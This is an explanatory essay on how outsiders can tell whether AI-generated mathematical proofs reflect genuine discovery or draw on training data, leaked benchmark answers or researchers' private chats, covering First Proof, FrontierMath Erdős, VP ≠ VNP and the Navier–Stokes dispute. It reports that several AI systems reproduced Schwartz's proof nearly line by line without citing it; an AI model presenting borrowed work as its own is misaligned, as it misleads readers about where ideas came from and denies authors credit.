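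OpenAI and Google did better than the public, using systems that outsiders could not inspect. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) puts the final count at five apparently correct proofs for OpenAI, about six for Google's Aletheia and three for the public. The companies may have had better models, better software around them, or help from mathematicians. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts. The organisers therefore ran every system themselves from the second round on.

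| Round | Protection against leaks | Who ran the systems | Problems solved, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Organisers turned off data sharing when they tried the questions on chatbots | The entrants | OpenAI 5, Google about 6, the public 3 |
| June 2026 | Contributors could discuss their problems only with AI services that promised to retain no data | First Proof | Four systems solved 7 between them |
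| October 2026 | Contributors had kept their solutions unpublished | First Proof | ProofCouncil 9, GPT-6 Astra 7, MerLean 4, Siege 3, Humanize 0 |

ProofCouncil is a harness, software that calls AI models many times and has them check one another's work. It uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), and cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. Siege, Anthropic's entry, submitted answers to only five problems. The October round was the first to deduct points for wrong answers, so it made sense to leave a problem blank. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the June and October scores into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

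A withheld answer is useful only if the developer has never received it. In the first round, Google kept the organisers' test chats for three days and OpenAI kept them for 30. The organisers read OpenAI's terms as allowing it to keep de-identified chats for longer. They tried to keep the answers private, but both companies had received the questions before the contest began. In the second round, the organisers relied on services that promised zero data retention, but outsiders cannot verify that promise. Contributors also had to keep their problems away from other AI systems, but this rule did not bind everyone who might have seen a draft. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, for example, had realised in 2023 that they could prove the result they contributed.

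Nature reported that the second round used problems that did not appear in the training data, but the organisers could say only that they knew of no published complete solutions. Even if the training data lacked full solutions, it may have contained the main ideas. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems did best on problems that resembled published results.

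### Open problems and dated cutoffs

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in a model's training data. Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from those still open on his site of Erdős problems in August 2026. He looked for problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research group, built a test around them. OpenAI had funded Epoch AI's original FrontierMath benchmark.

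In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom accept only formal proofs. A model has to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean, and the program Comparator checks that the proof is valid and that its statement is identical to the official one. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The model has no internet access but can read an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Outsiders therefore know which papers the model could consult while it worked, but not which ones it was trained on.

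In the first published results, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, settled none. Astra also refuted a conjecture that Erdős had called "perhaps my first serious problem", but the attempt cost $405, too much for the result to count. Further attempts, mostly with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in OpenAI's October release.

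Adamczewski and Bloom reason that nobody knew a proof of any of the conjectures in August 2026, so a model with an earlier cutoff cannot have learned one. Epoch AI gives June 2026 as the latest published cutoff of any model it had tested by the end of October. But OpenAI says some of GPT-6 Astra's training data dates from as late as 6 August. This discrepancy hardly affects the first scores, because the conjectures were still open in August. It would matter more for later models, since Epoch AI says conjectures solved before a model's cutoff can be left out when comparing scores. If the stated cutoff is two months too early, the comparison could include conjectures whose solutions were in the model's training data.

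Even if the cutoff is accurate, the training data could include an unpublished proof from a mathematician's chat history. The model could also have found a proof itself during training. Fifty of the 68 Lean statements come from a public library of open conjectures, which a developer can use for reinforcement learning. If a model had solved one of them in training and later reproduced the proof, the result would be a genuine discovery, but the test would have measured recall, and the $300 would understate the discovery's cost. OpenAI does not list the problems it trains on, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

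#### An open problem can have an easy answer

Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their test does not measure how new the ideas in a solution are. Even a famous problem, they write, "may fall to a small tweak of existing methods that was previously missed". GPT-6 Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, shows how difficult this is to judge. The conjecture concerns trees, which are connected graphs without closed loops:

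*If n ≥ k, a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points.*

Let m be the number of edges. The proof counts the ways to put all n points in order and then mark one point that shares an edge with the first. There are 2m ways to choose the first point and the marked point, because either end of each edge can come first. The points after the first can go in any of (n − 1)! orders, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!.

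For any tree T with k points, an argument by induction shows that

2m(n − 1)! ≤ C(T) + (k − 2)n!,

where C(T) is the number of these arrangements in which the points up to and including the marked one contain a copy of T rooted at the first point. If the graph has no copy of T, then C(T) is zero. Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so any graph with more edges than that must contain the tree.

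Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Counting orderings is an old technique in combinatorics, but the conjecture had stayed open for more than sixty years. Specialists would have to judge whether applying the technique here is a major new idea or a small adjustment, and the benchmark gives the same credit either way. Of Astra's five solutions, Bloom found a different one the most difficult. It concerns how many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern, and he expects mathematicians to need some time to work out how it relates to the substantial existing research.

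### Specialists who look for the source

A specialist can also start from a model's output and search for earlier versions of its ideas. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 AI-written research documents, rather than rate how new the documents seemed. The experts judged that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed significantly from earlier work. The source papers' authors confirmed these cases. The 12 documents did not acknowledge their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors failed to catch them.

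Only a small fraction of the other 38 documents seemed completely new, although most research resembles earlier work to some degree. The sample is also small, so even if the 50 documents were chosen at random, the true rate of serious borrowing could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. That rate describes the systems that wrote those documents and can't be assumed to hold for a frontier model's proofs in 2026.

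First Proof's second round provides an example from mathematics. In 2025 Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof that a paper Möbius band, a strip joined into a loop with a half twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he wrote a related problem about surfaces made of flat triangles, so that a model could not just quote his theorem. Before the test, he registered a description of his central idea and predicted that a model would have to find its own proof or translate his. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own.

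Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof. Several solutions followed his phrasing, in places line by line, and used his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H. None cited his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues say they would have flagged a human submission like this for plagiarism. First Proof publishes the systems' logs, so a reader can check whether a system downloaded Schwartz's paper during the test. If it did not, the labels almost certainly came from training.

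The comparison was much easier because Schwartz had written down the key idea before seeing any AI solution. Without such a record, specialists may disagree about which step matters or convince themselves afterwards that a solution was obvious. Daniel Litt told Howlett that "nothing in math is totally without precedent" (*First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, 2026).

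Models have become better at citing sources. First Proof (2026) reports that in the October round, referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil uses Astra as a base model, so a more thorough system must be able to find some of the citations Astra missed.

Experts can prove that an idea is old by finding an earlier source, as DeepMind's team did with many of Aletheia's answers. If they find none, a source may still exist in a field they don't know or in a private chat they cannot read.

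### Repeating a result with public training data

Outsiders could get around a developer's secrecy by repeating its result with a model such as OLMo, whose training data anyone can search. If OLMo found the same key idea as the developer's proprietary model, and a careful search of OLMo's data turned up no source, this would suggest that a model can derive the idea from public material. It would weaken the suspicion that only a copy of the idea in private training data could explain the proprietary model's result, though it would not prove that the proprietary model had derived the idea.

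The main obstacle is that open models are much weaker. Humanize, the system that solved none of the October problems, runs on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its submissions cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them contained major errors. Reviewers thought Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading frontier model of December 2025. Kimi K3 is also only open-weight, and its training data is as closed to outsiders as OpenAI's.

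A failed attempt at replication would therefore provide very little evidence of where a frontier model got its idea. A short, elementary proof like the one for the Erdős–Sós conjecture would be a more realistic target than a 199-page paper on the zeta function. The researchers would need an open model whose training data ended before OpenAI and Epoch AI began publishing solutions, since a later corpus might contain the proof.

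Researchers could also give the open model increasingly detailed hints. They might start with the conjecture alone, then suggest counting orderings, and finally supply the inequality that the proof needs. If the model succeeded after the first hint, the missing idea would probably be small. If it needed the inequality, either the idea was harder to find or the model was too weak. The researchers could test the second explanation by giving the model problems of similar difficulty whose solutions are known to be absent from its training data.

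With enough computing power, researchers could remove every document about a technique from the open corpus, retrain the model and see whether it still found the proof. Only the developer could run this test on a frontier model. Unless it does, a successful replication with the open model can't rule out that the frontier model drew on a draft or a set of expert solutions that the open corpus lacks.

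### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture about the permanent that Leslie Valiant had posed in 1979. To calculate the permanent of a square table of numbers, one picks a number from each row without using any column twice, multiplies the picked numbers, and adds up the products for every possible way of picking. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts some of them. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

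The formulas for the determinant and the permanent differ only in their signs. A computer can calculate a large determinant quickly, but with the best known method for the permanent, the work keeps doubling as the table grows (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*, 2026). VP is the class of formulas that a computer can calculate with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications, and VNP is a class that contains VP and the permanent. Valiant conjectured that the two classes differ.

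For more than forty years, nobody had proved that the permanent of an m × m table needs more than about m² log m operations, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The new proofs show that the number grows faster than any polynomial in m, such as m¹⁰ or m¹⁰⁰. The exception is number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Plus and minus are the same in those systems, so the permanent equals the determinant and a proof has to use a different formula. Anthropic's paper also covers them.

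The Anthropic paper is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the result and wrote both the paper and the formal proof, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI published its paper three hours and 47 minutes later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean. We can infer little about the mathematics from the difference in length, because one formalisation may spell out background that another takes from a library.

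News reports differ on how the proofs are related. 新智元 writes that the companies took different routes, and miho (2026), in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, calls the proofs independently developed. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, is more precise, reporting that some of the ideas are similar but some key steps differ. 张 also relays New Scientist's interview with Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge, who considers the advance far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

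If Gur is right, the published literature probably did not contain a nearly complete proof that both models could have copied. Neither company seems to have copied the other's release, since OpenAI would have had less than four hours to devise different key steps and formalise them. The release times do not show when the models found their proofs, because a company can hold back a finished proof until a rival publishes.

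The two models' proofs of the same theorem are weak evidence about their sources, because VP ≠ VNP was one of the best-known open problems in complexity theory and two companies looking for impressive results could easily have chosen it separately. The similar ideas are more informative, but they could come from the literature both models trained on, the nature of the problem, or a private source. Human discoveries raise the same difficulty. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem in 1896, and both built on ideas Bernhard Riemann had published in 1859.

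It is tempting to treat the different key steps as proof that the models did not share a source. The repeated attempts on FrontierMath Erdős suggest caution, because GPT-6 Astra often solved the same problem in different ways:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments | Pairs of attempts with the same argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős-1 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Erdős-74 | 6 | 3 | between 3 and 6 of 15 |
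| Erdős-126 | 4 | 3 | 1 of 6 |

The last column follows from the counts that Adamczewski and Bloom give after what they call a superficial examination. The same model, with the same training data, produced all four proofs of Erdős-126, yet in five of the six pairs the two proofs used different arguments. Two companies' models could therefore learn from the same documents and still produce proofs with different key steps.

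Repeated attempts give outsiders another modest test. If a model had memorised one complete proof, it would probably return to that proof most of the time. Astra's attempts on Erdős-74 and Erdős-126 varied, which is some evidence against simple recitation. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that a single borrowed idea helped with all the attempts. Astra's attempts on Erdős-1 agreed, which could mean that it was recalling something or that the problem has one natural solution.

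Together, the two VP ≠ VNP proofs are better evidence of discovery than either would be alone, mainly because their differences make it unlikely that both models were repeating a single hidden proof. Those differences do not rule out a common source for the ideas the proofs share. For example, a complexity theorist might have pasted an unpublished draft into both ChatGPT and Claude to get a second opinion. If both companies trained on those conversations, the same private idea could have reached two otherwise unrelated models.

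## Unpublished research in users' prompts: the Navier–Stokes dispute

For most of a year, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge put their drafts on the equations of fluid motion into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Millennium Prize problem they were working towards. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on their sessions. OpenAI has since made several statements that cover different things, and outsiders cannot check any of them.

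### Forced and unforced blowup

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid that cannot be compressed:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is an outside force, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. If ν is zero, these become the Euler equations. Mathematicians call the problem unforced if f is zero. Blowup means that a fluid that starts moving smoothly reaches infinite speed somewhere after a finite time.

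The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts four kinds of solution, labelled A to D. A and B are proofs that an unforced fluid always stays smooth. C and D are examples of a fluid that breaks down, and may include a smooth force. OpenAI's agents proved C and D, which leaves open whether a viscous fluid can break down without a force.

When a force is allowed, one can pick any velocity u that blows up, put it into the equation and solve for the force f, but f usually becomes infinite too. The difficulty is choosing u so that the terms that blow up cancel one another and leave f smooth.

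Diego Córdoba, of Madrid's Institute for Mathematical Sciences, and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University, had been developing this approach in public for years. Quanta Magazine traces it to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised when most of the field relied on computer-assisted proofs. The two build a solution from infinitely many layers. Each layer is well behaved and needs only a smooth force, but together they produce a blowup. By 2023 they had used this method to produce a blowup for a version of the Euler equations. The layers' combined force was too rough for the Clay problem, so the remaining step was to arrange the layers so that this force stayed smooth.

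| Result | Viscosity | Outside force | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, by 2023 | None | Rough | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa |
| Euler, 15 August 2026 | None | Smooth | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI models |
| Euler, early September 2026 | None | None | OpenAI's agents |
| Navier–Stokes, 5 September 2026 | Yes | Smooth | OpenAI's agents |

### From the drafts to the proof

Buckmaster describes his work with Alpöge as a personal collaboration that did not involve New York University or Anthropic. They used Claude and Codex, the latter mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Willison. They made slow progress for most of the year. They first obtained a blowup with a smooth force for a simpler equation, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material. On 15 August they obtained one for the Euler equations, and Lean accepted the proof on 22 August. Buckmaster called the first version,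 which an AI model had written, the most horrendous proof he had ever read, and he and Alpöge began rewriting it so that people could follow it.

OpenAI began training its new internal model on 28 August. On Tuesday 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote afterwards, as Axios reported. The rumour was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the problem for the Euler equations with a smooth force, which is not a Millennium problem. They also believed they had a proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but had not finished checking it.

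On 3 September Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI to correct the rumour. He said that he and Alpöge had results they were confident in, but the email contained no mathematics. Buckmaster says Alpöge had already received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI.

Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They had a proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. If the Euler group started with the rest, it finished on 3 or 4 September, which is also when an email arrived from Buckmaster, a specialist in fluid equations. OpenAI says it chose Navier–Stokes because of the Euler solution. Dated prompts would show whether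 it made that choice before or after receiving the email.

Buckmaster spoke with OpenAI twice on 6 September. He says he first heard that the model had simply received the problem statement. During the call he learned that a team had been involved, that it had started the model on easier problems, and that Codex had helped write the prompt he had seen. OpenAI's announcement two days later confirmed that the model had started on easier problems and described several other human decisions. Even if the first account was an honest simplification, the episode is a reason to want records as well as assurances.

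The two sides also describe OpenAI's offer differently. The company says it proposed a joint announcement and offered to show the pair all its prompts. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered either to publish its result the day after the pair published theirs or to have him alone write the paper on OpenAI's result. He also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, wanted Alpöge excluded as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Buckmaster declined both offers and published with Alpöge late on 7 September.

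There is less dispute over who proved the theorems first. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority for Euler with a smooth force and claims priority for Navier–Stokes, but does not claim the prize money. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official problem description, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

### What OpenAI's statements cover

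Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster's account of the calls and a later denial that OpenAI gave to the New York Times. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports what Bubeck told journalists on the day of the announcement. Together with the announcement itself, they give five statements to compare:

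| Date | Statement | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 September, to Buckmaster | The model did not look up user data | Agents searching users' accounts while they worked | Training |
| 8 September, announcement | The researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before its release, and "no specific user data was accessed" to solve the problem | Researchers or agents opening the drafts | Training on sessions without names attached |
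| 8 September, announcement | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's usage helped improve its models, but thinks it unlikely | Nothing | Whether this happened, and how much it helped |
| 8 September, Bubeck | "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models" | People feeding the pair's work to the agents | Training, and the effect of the rumour |
| 9 September, to the New York Times | It is "impossible" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months influenced the system, even through training | Any effect of those prompts | Older prompts, Alpöge's prompts and other products |

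Only the last statement rules out training, and only from about 9 July onwards. The Euler breakthrough falls within that period, so if the denial is true, the model did not learn the finished Euler proof from Buckmaster's sessions. But most of the year's work is older. That earlier work may include the pair's first success with a smooth force, on the porous-media equation, which Buckmaster dates only to some time before mid-August. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method lacked a smooth force, so an early draft showing how to get one could have helped a model even without the Euler proof.

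The denial also names only Buckmaster. He refers to "our sessions in Codex", and some of these may have been on Alpöge's account.

OpenAI's admission of 8 September and its denial of 9 September are compatible. Taken literally, they mean the company can rule out recent prompts but not older ones. It has not publicly explained the two-month limit. One possible reason is a delay between collecting conversations and training on them, which would let OpenAI rule out recent prompts without looking at anyone's account. Publishing the length of any such delay would have very little downside for the company and would help other users with the same question.

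Buckmaster wrote, "I do not know whether our data was used," and "I am not accusing anyone of anything." Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter, went further and said that all the labs read users' chats and copy their ideas, but Smithsonian Magazine's account includes no evidence for this.

### How similar the methods were

Altman wrote that the two approaches "appear to be different", and OpenAI said in its announcement that the proofs "differ significantly". Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge. Scientific American reported, however, that the model's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs, and Quanta Magazine found that both teams had relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

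Considering the two equations separately resolves much of the conflict. OpenAI's Euler proof needs no force and seems to have little in common with the pair's Euler proof, which uses a smooth force. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also uses a smooth force. The question is how agents that had just received a solution without a force came to use one.

The word "forced" made Buckmaster suspicious. Almost nobody else he knew was taking that approach, and he doubted that a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. But versions C and D of the official problem allow a force, and OpenAI says it gave those versions to separate groups of agents from the start, so the idea of using a force did not have to come from a leak. A shared method of keeping the force smooth would be much better evidence of borrowing, and specialists can check for one by comparing the published proofs.

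OpenAI's Euler result is hard to explain as a copy. The agents proved it with zero force, which is a special case of the smooth force Buckmaster and Alpöge had used, so in that respect the agents' result is stronger. This doesn't quite rule out help from the drafts, since Buckmaster wrote that his and Alpöge's unfinished work on Navier–Stokes with weaker friction suggested a path to unforced Euler.

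### Three explanations

#### Public papers and a rumour

The agents could read a cached copy of the internet, which probably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. The papers may also have been in their training data. Moving from Euler to Navier–Stokes was an obvious plan, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University called it "the natural path" in Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*.

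The rumour motivated OpenAI by suggesting that a language model might be able to solve a problem of this size. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can be enough for somebody to set agents to find it. He calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of them, or roughly $6.5 million at the same rate. OpenAI would have had less reason to spend that much in a week if it had not thought that somebody else had just succeeded.

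#### The drafts in the training data

The drafts could have helped the model only if OpenAI trained it on some of the sessions and it retained something useful from them. One conversation would probably leave little trace among trillions of tokens. But repetition is among the best predictors of memorisation, and when two people revise a paper with a coding agent for months, the agent may read the same files in session after session. Removing duplicates before training would reduce the effect, but OpenAI has not said in this dispute how it processes such sessions.

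The evidence for this explanation is weak. It consists of the similar method and OpenAI's admission that it could not rule out a contribution. The public papers can account for much of the similarity, and any company that trains on some user data could make the same admission about almost any result. The 9 September denial is evidence against the explanation for the most important weeks, but only as far as one trusts OpenAI to have checked.

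#### Independent discovery

The agents' proof draws so heavily on the published papers that they are unlikely to have invented the whole approach without them. They could more plausibly have started from those papers and worked out for themselves how to keep the force smooth. Their unforced Euler proof suggests that they were capable of this, as does OpenAI's October release of full or partial solutions to 372 problems across mathematics. A model that can solve such problems does not need a leaked draft to take one more step in a published programme. But users had surely discussed many of those problems with ChatGPT as well, so the October results don't rule out a leak.

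Most likely, the method came from public papers, the rumour prompted OpenAI to spend the money, and the agents found the missing step. Older drafts may have helped, but no public evidence shows that they did.

#### Records that could decide the matter

OpenAI could search all the model's training data for the pair's drafts, including data added for the version the agents switched to partway through their work. Buckmaster and Alpöge could supply text from their originals, so the search would work even if OpenAI had removed their names. A match would show that the model had trained on their work. If the search found nothing, the strength of that evidence would depend on how well it could recognise the same idea in different words.

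The agents' logs would help to show where the missing step came from. If an agent opened one of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers and its group then worked out the smooth force over thousands of messages, with false starts, that would support discovery from public sources. If the step instead appeared almost complete in an early message, and no page the agents had opened contained it, training data would be a more likely source. The timestamped prompts would show whether people at OpenAI steered the agents towards a force after learning who was behind the rumour. Peter Woit asked for most of this in *A Modest Proposal*.

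Proving that the drafts had no influence would be much harder, because OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them and run both versions on Navier–Stokes many times, at several million dollars a run. The experiment would be unnecessary if a search showed that the drafts were never in the training data.

### Andreas Thom's conversations with ChatGPT

The Verge's *Mathematicians want proof OpenAI didn’t use their work* reported that Buckmaster's statement prompted another mathematician, Andreas Thom, to publish his own complaint. OpenAI's August proof that a non-sofic group exists was based partly on Thom's published work with Gábor Kun. According to heise online's *Streit um KI-Beweise* (2026), Thom asked whether unpublished research from ChatGPT conversations could have gone into the company's mathematical breakthroughs.

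Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent months discussing with ChatGPT what he calls the expander matching problem. Soon after the August announcement, he wrote to Bubeck and Mark Sellke at OpenAI to ask whether the conversations had been part of the training data, and whether the model could access them while working on the proof. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes Sellke's answer: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

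When Thom saw OpenAI's more guarded wording about Navier–Stokes, he concluded that Sellke must have been answering only the question about direct access. He called the reply "plainly dishonest", which goes further than the evidence. Sellke's sentence can be read as an answer to both questions, and he may have had a good basis for it that he did not explain. OpenAI may also have known more about the data used for its August model than about the data for the model it was still training in September. But OpenAI gave Thom no way to tell whether Sellke's answer was based on a careful check or was a confident guess.

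His question is more serious because Astra's main contribution, matching the separate expanders that Kun's theorem produces, seems close to what Thom and his colleague had been discussing in the conversations. Thom was also surprised that the model had used his approach, because he thought methods from quantum games looked more promising.

However, the two theorems that Astra connected were already published, and anyone who tried to combine them would have run into the matching problem. Thom describes the two of them as working on the problem, not as having solved it, so the conversations may have contained questions and partial attempts without the decisive step. Partial attempts can still help a model, particularly if they show which ideas fail.

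According to Notebookcheck, Thom switched off training on 29 June. Earlier conversations could still have been eligible for training. GPT-6 Astra's latest training data dates from 6 August, which is late enough to include them, though the internal version that wrote the August proofs may have had an earlier cutoff.

Thom does not claim to have proof. He wants OpenAI to disclose the basis of its denial, including which datasets it used, which settings applied to his account and what it means by de-identified data. The company had not publicly addressed his posts by 10 September.

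Neither case appears to have led to a published audit by early December, though the dispute prompted a declaration by Fields medallists. *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians* (Landymore, 2026) reports that at the end of October Altman acknowledged that AI was disrupting mathematics but said the work must continue.

### Which conversations OpenAI can train on

Whether OpenAI trains on a user's prompts depends first on the type of account. OpenAI says it does not train on enterprise customers' data by default. On personal ChatGPT accounts, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" allows training unless the user turns it off. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would stop training on data sent from customers' own software through its API unless the customer opted in.

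Buckmaster paid OpenAI from his own research funds, but he did not specify the type of account or its settings in his statement. A professor who buys a personal subscription gets the default settings for personal accounts, even if a university grant pays for it.

Opting out applies only to new conversations and doesn't remove old ones from models already trained on them. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a response, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Co-authors also have separate settings. If four people work on a paper and one pastes it into an account with the default settings, the other three gain very little from having opted out.

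Users have no direct way to verify that OpenAI respects the setting. They could invent two false but memorable facts, discuss one in an account with training on and the other in an account with training off, and ask later models about both. If a model reproduced the second fact, that would be strong evidence of a breach, but reproducing neither would show little, because models fail to retain most of what appears only once in their training data.

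### What remains after a name is gone

OpenAI's phrase "de-identified data derived from their usage" could mean many things. Willison complains that AI companies do not explain what it means to use someone's data to improve a model. He once asked someone at OpenAI whether a password-like key that Codex had read could turn up in another user's session. The person assured him that the company worked hard to prevent this, but would not describe how.

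A developer can learn from a conversation in several ways:

- It can train the model to predict the text of the conversation, which carries the highest risk of word-for-word recall.
- It can have an older model answer the user's prompts and train a newer model on the answers.
- It can turn the user's task into a reinforcement learning problem, such as finishing a proof with a gap in it.
- It can ask people to rate the model's responses and train it to produce more of the kind they prefer.

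Only the first method requires training on the user's own sentences. With the third, a model could learn to fill the gap in someone's proof without reproducing any of its text, so a search of the model's output for copied text would find nothing.

De-identification doesn't help with this. In the invented message "Levent, the total force stays smooth if each layer is much thinner than the last," a filter would replace the name and leave everything another mathematician or a model could use. Thom likewise says that removing a name does not remove "the intellectual content of a mathematical idea".

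In a small field, an idea alone may identify its author. If Buckmaster is right that almost nobody else was pursuing a smooth force, a specialist who read an anonymous draft about it could guess who wrote it. De-identification might therefore fail to hide the author from experts, while making it harder for the author to find out later what happened to the draft.

### The people who read the chats

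*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses some real conversations to improve its models. Using leaked documents and prompts, Cox found that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read what people had typed into ChatGPT, sometimes whole conversations. The contractors summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and criticise several ChatGPT responses.

The contractors do not see usernames, but they see a summary of the user's earlier requests above some prompts, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI told Cox that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before the prompts reach reviewers. The company acknowledges in its description of the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references. Anthropic also confirmed that it uses human review to improve its models.

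Under the guides that Cox saw, reviewers should reward responses that are accurate, clear and suitably warm, and discourage flattery. His report does not connect the project with mathematics or with the two disputes. The chance that a contractor read any particular research conversation is probably small, since ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. Most reviewers would be unlikely to recognise a new lemma, but the model could still learn from it. If a reviewer prefers the response that contains the lemma, training can make similar responses more likely.

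OpenAI said that "the researchers and the agents" had not seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on Navier–Stokes, but that statement does not cover contractors who review chats, such as those on Project Lily. Cox's report concerns ChatGPT conversations, and there is no evidence that any reviewer saw the pair's Codex sessions. Still, OpenAI's assurance would be more useful to other researchers if it covered everyone who can read a user's prompts.

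## Paying experts to write training data

Developers receive research from people who ask ChatGPT or Codex for help, and they also pay specialists to write mathematical problems, solutions and corrections that nobody has published. If a specialist includes an unpublished lemma, a model could learn it and use it months later in a proof. A literature search would find no source for the lemma, as with one from a private chat.

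### From an order to a trained model

For example, a developer that wants to improve its model's algebraic geometry can order training data from an intermediary such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing or Snorkel AI. The intermediary recruits specialists, pays them and checks their work. Mercor's *Mathematics Researchers (Part-time)* describes the process for mathematicians, who send in a CV, take a 20-minute interview with an AI system and join a pool from which Mercor invites people to specific projects. There they may write a problem with its solution and a reference answer, grade a model's proof step by step, or point out where a model reached a correct answer by an argument that does not prove it.

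Many specialists write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a model's answers. The Verge's article *Feeding the machine* reports that a rubric can take ten hours or more to write and that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for one training run.

More than one company can stand between the specialist and the buyer. *Piecework jobs creating Lean 4 training corpora for LLMs* (Ericson, 2025) describes an offer to write some of 3,000 Lean proofs for Project Numina, a non-profit with a €3 million grant from a trading firm. Kili Technology recruited the writers, and the freelancing platform Upwork handled the payments. Whoever eventually trains on a proof may therefore not know who wrote it, and the author may not be human. Ericson passed Kili's entrance test by getting DeepSeek's R1 model to prove the three sample theorems, which took about half an hour. The project's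 rules forbade this for paid work, but other people have presumably thought of it too.

An expert's trick can reach the model in several ways, depending on how the developer uses the material. Suppose an expert submits this problem:

*Calculate 1·1! + 2·2! + 3·3! + … + 20·20!.*

The sum is easier than it looks because k·k! equals (k + 1)! − k!, so nearly all the terms cancel, leaving 21! − 1. This identity is well known, but in this example it stands for the expert's unpublished trick.

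- If the developer trains the model to predict the expert's solution token by token, the model sees the trick directly.
- If the developer uses reinforcement learning and the grader checks only the final answer, the model never sees the trick. It has to find its own way to 21! − 1.
- If the grader follows a rubric that gives points for rewriting k·k! as a difference, training favours attempts that use the trick, even if they go wrong later. The model never reads the solution, but the rewards lead it towards the expert's method.
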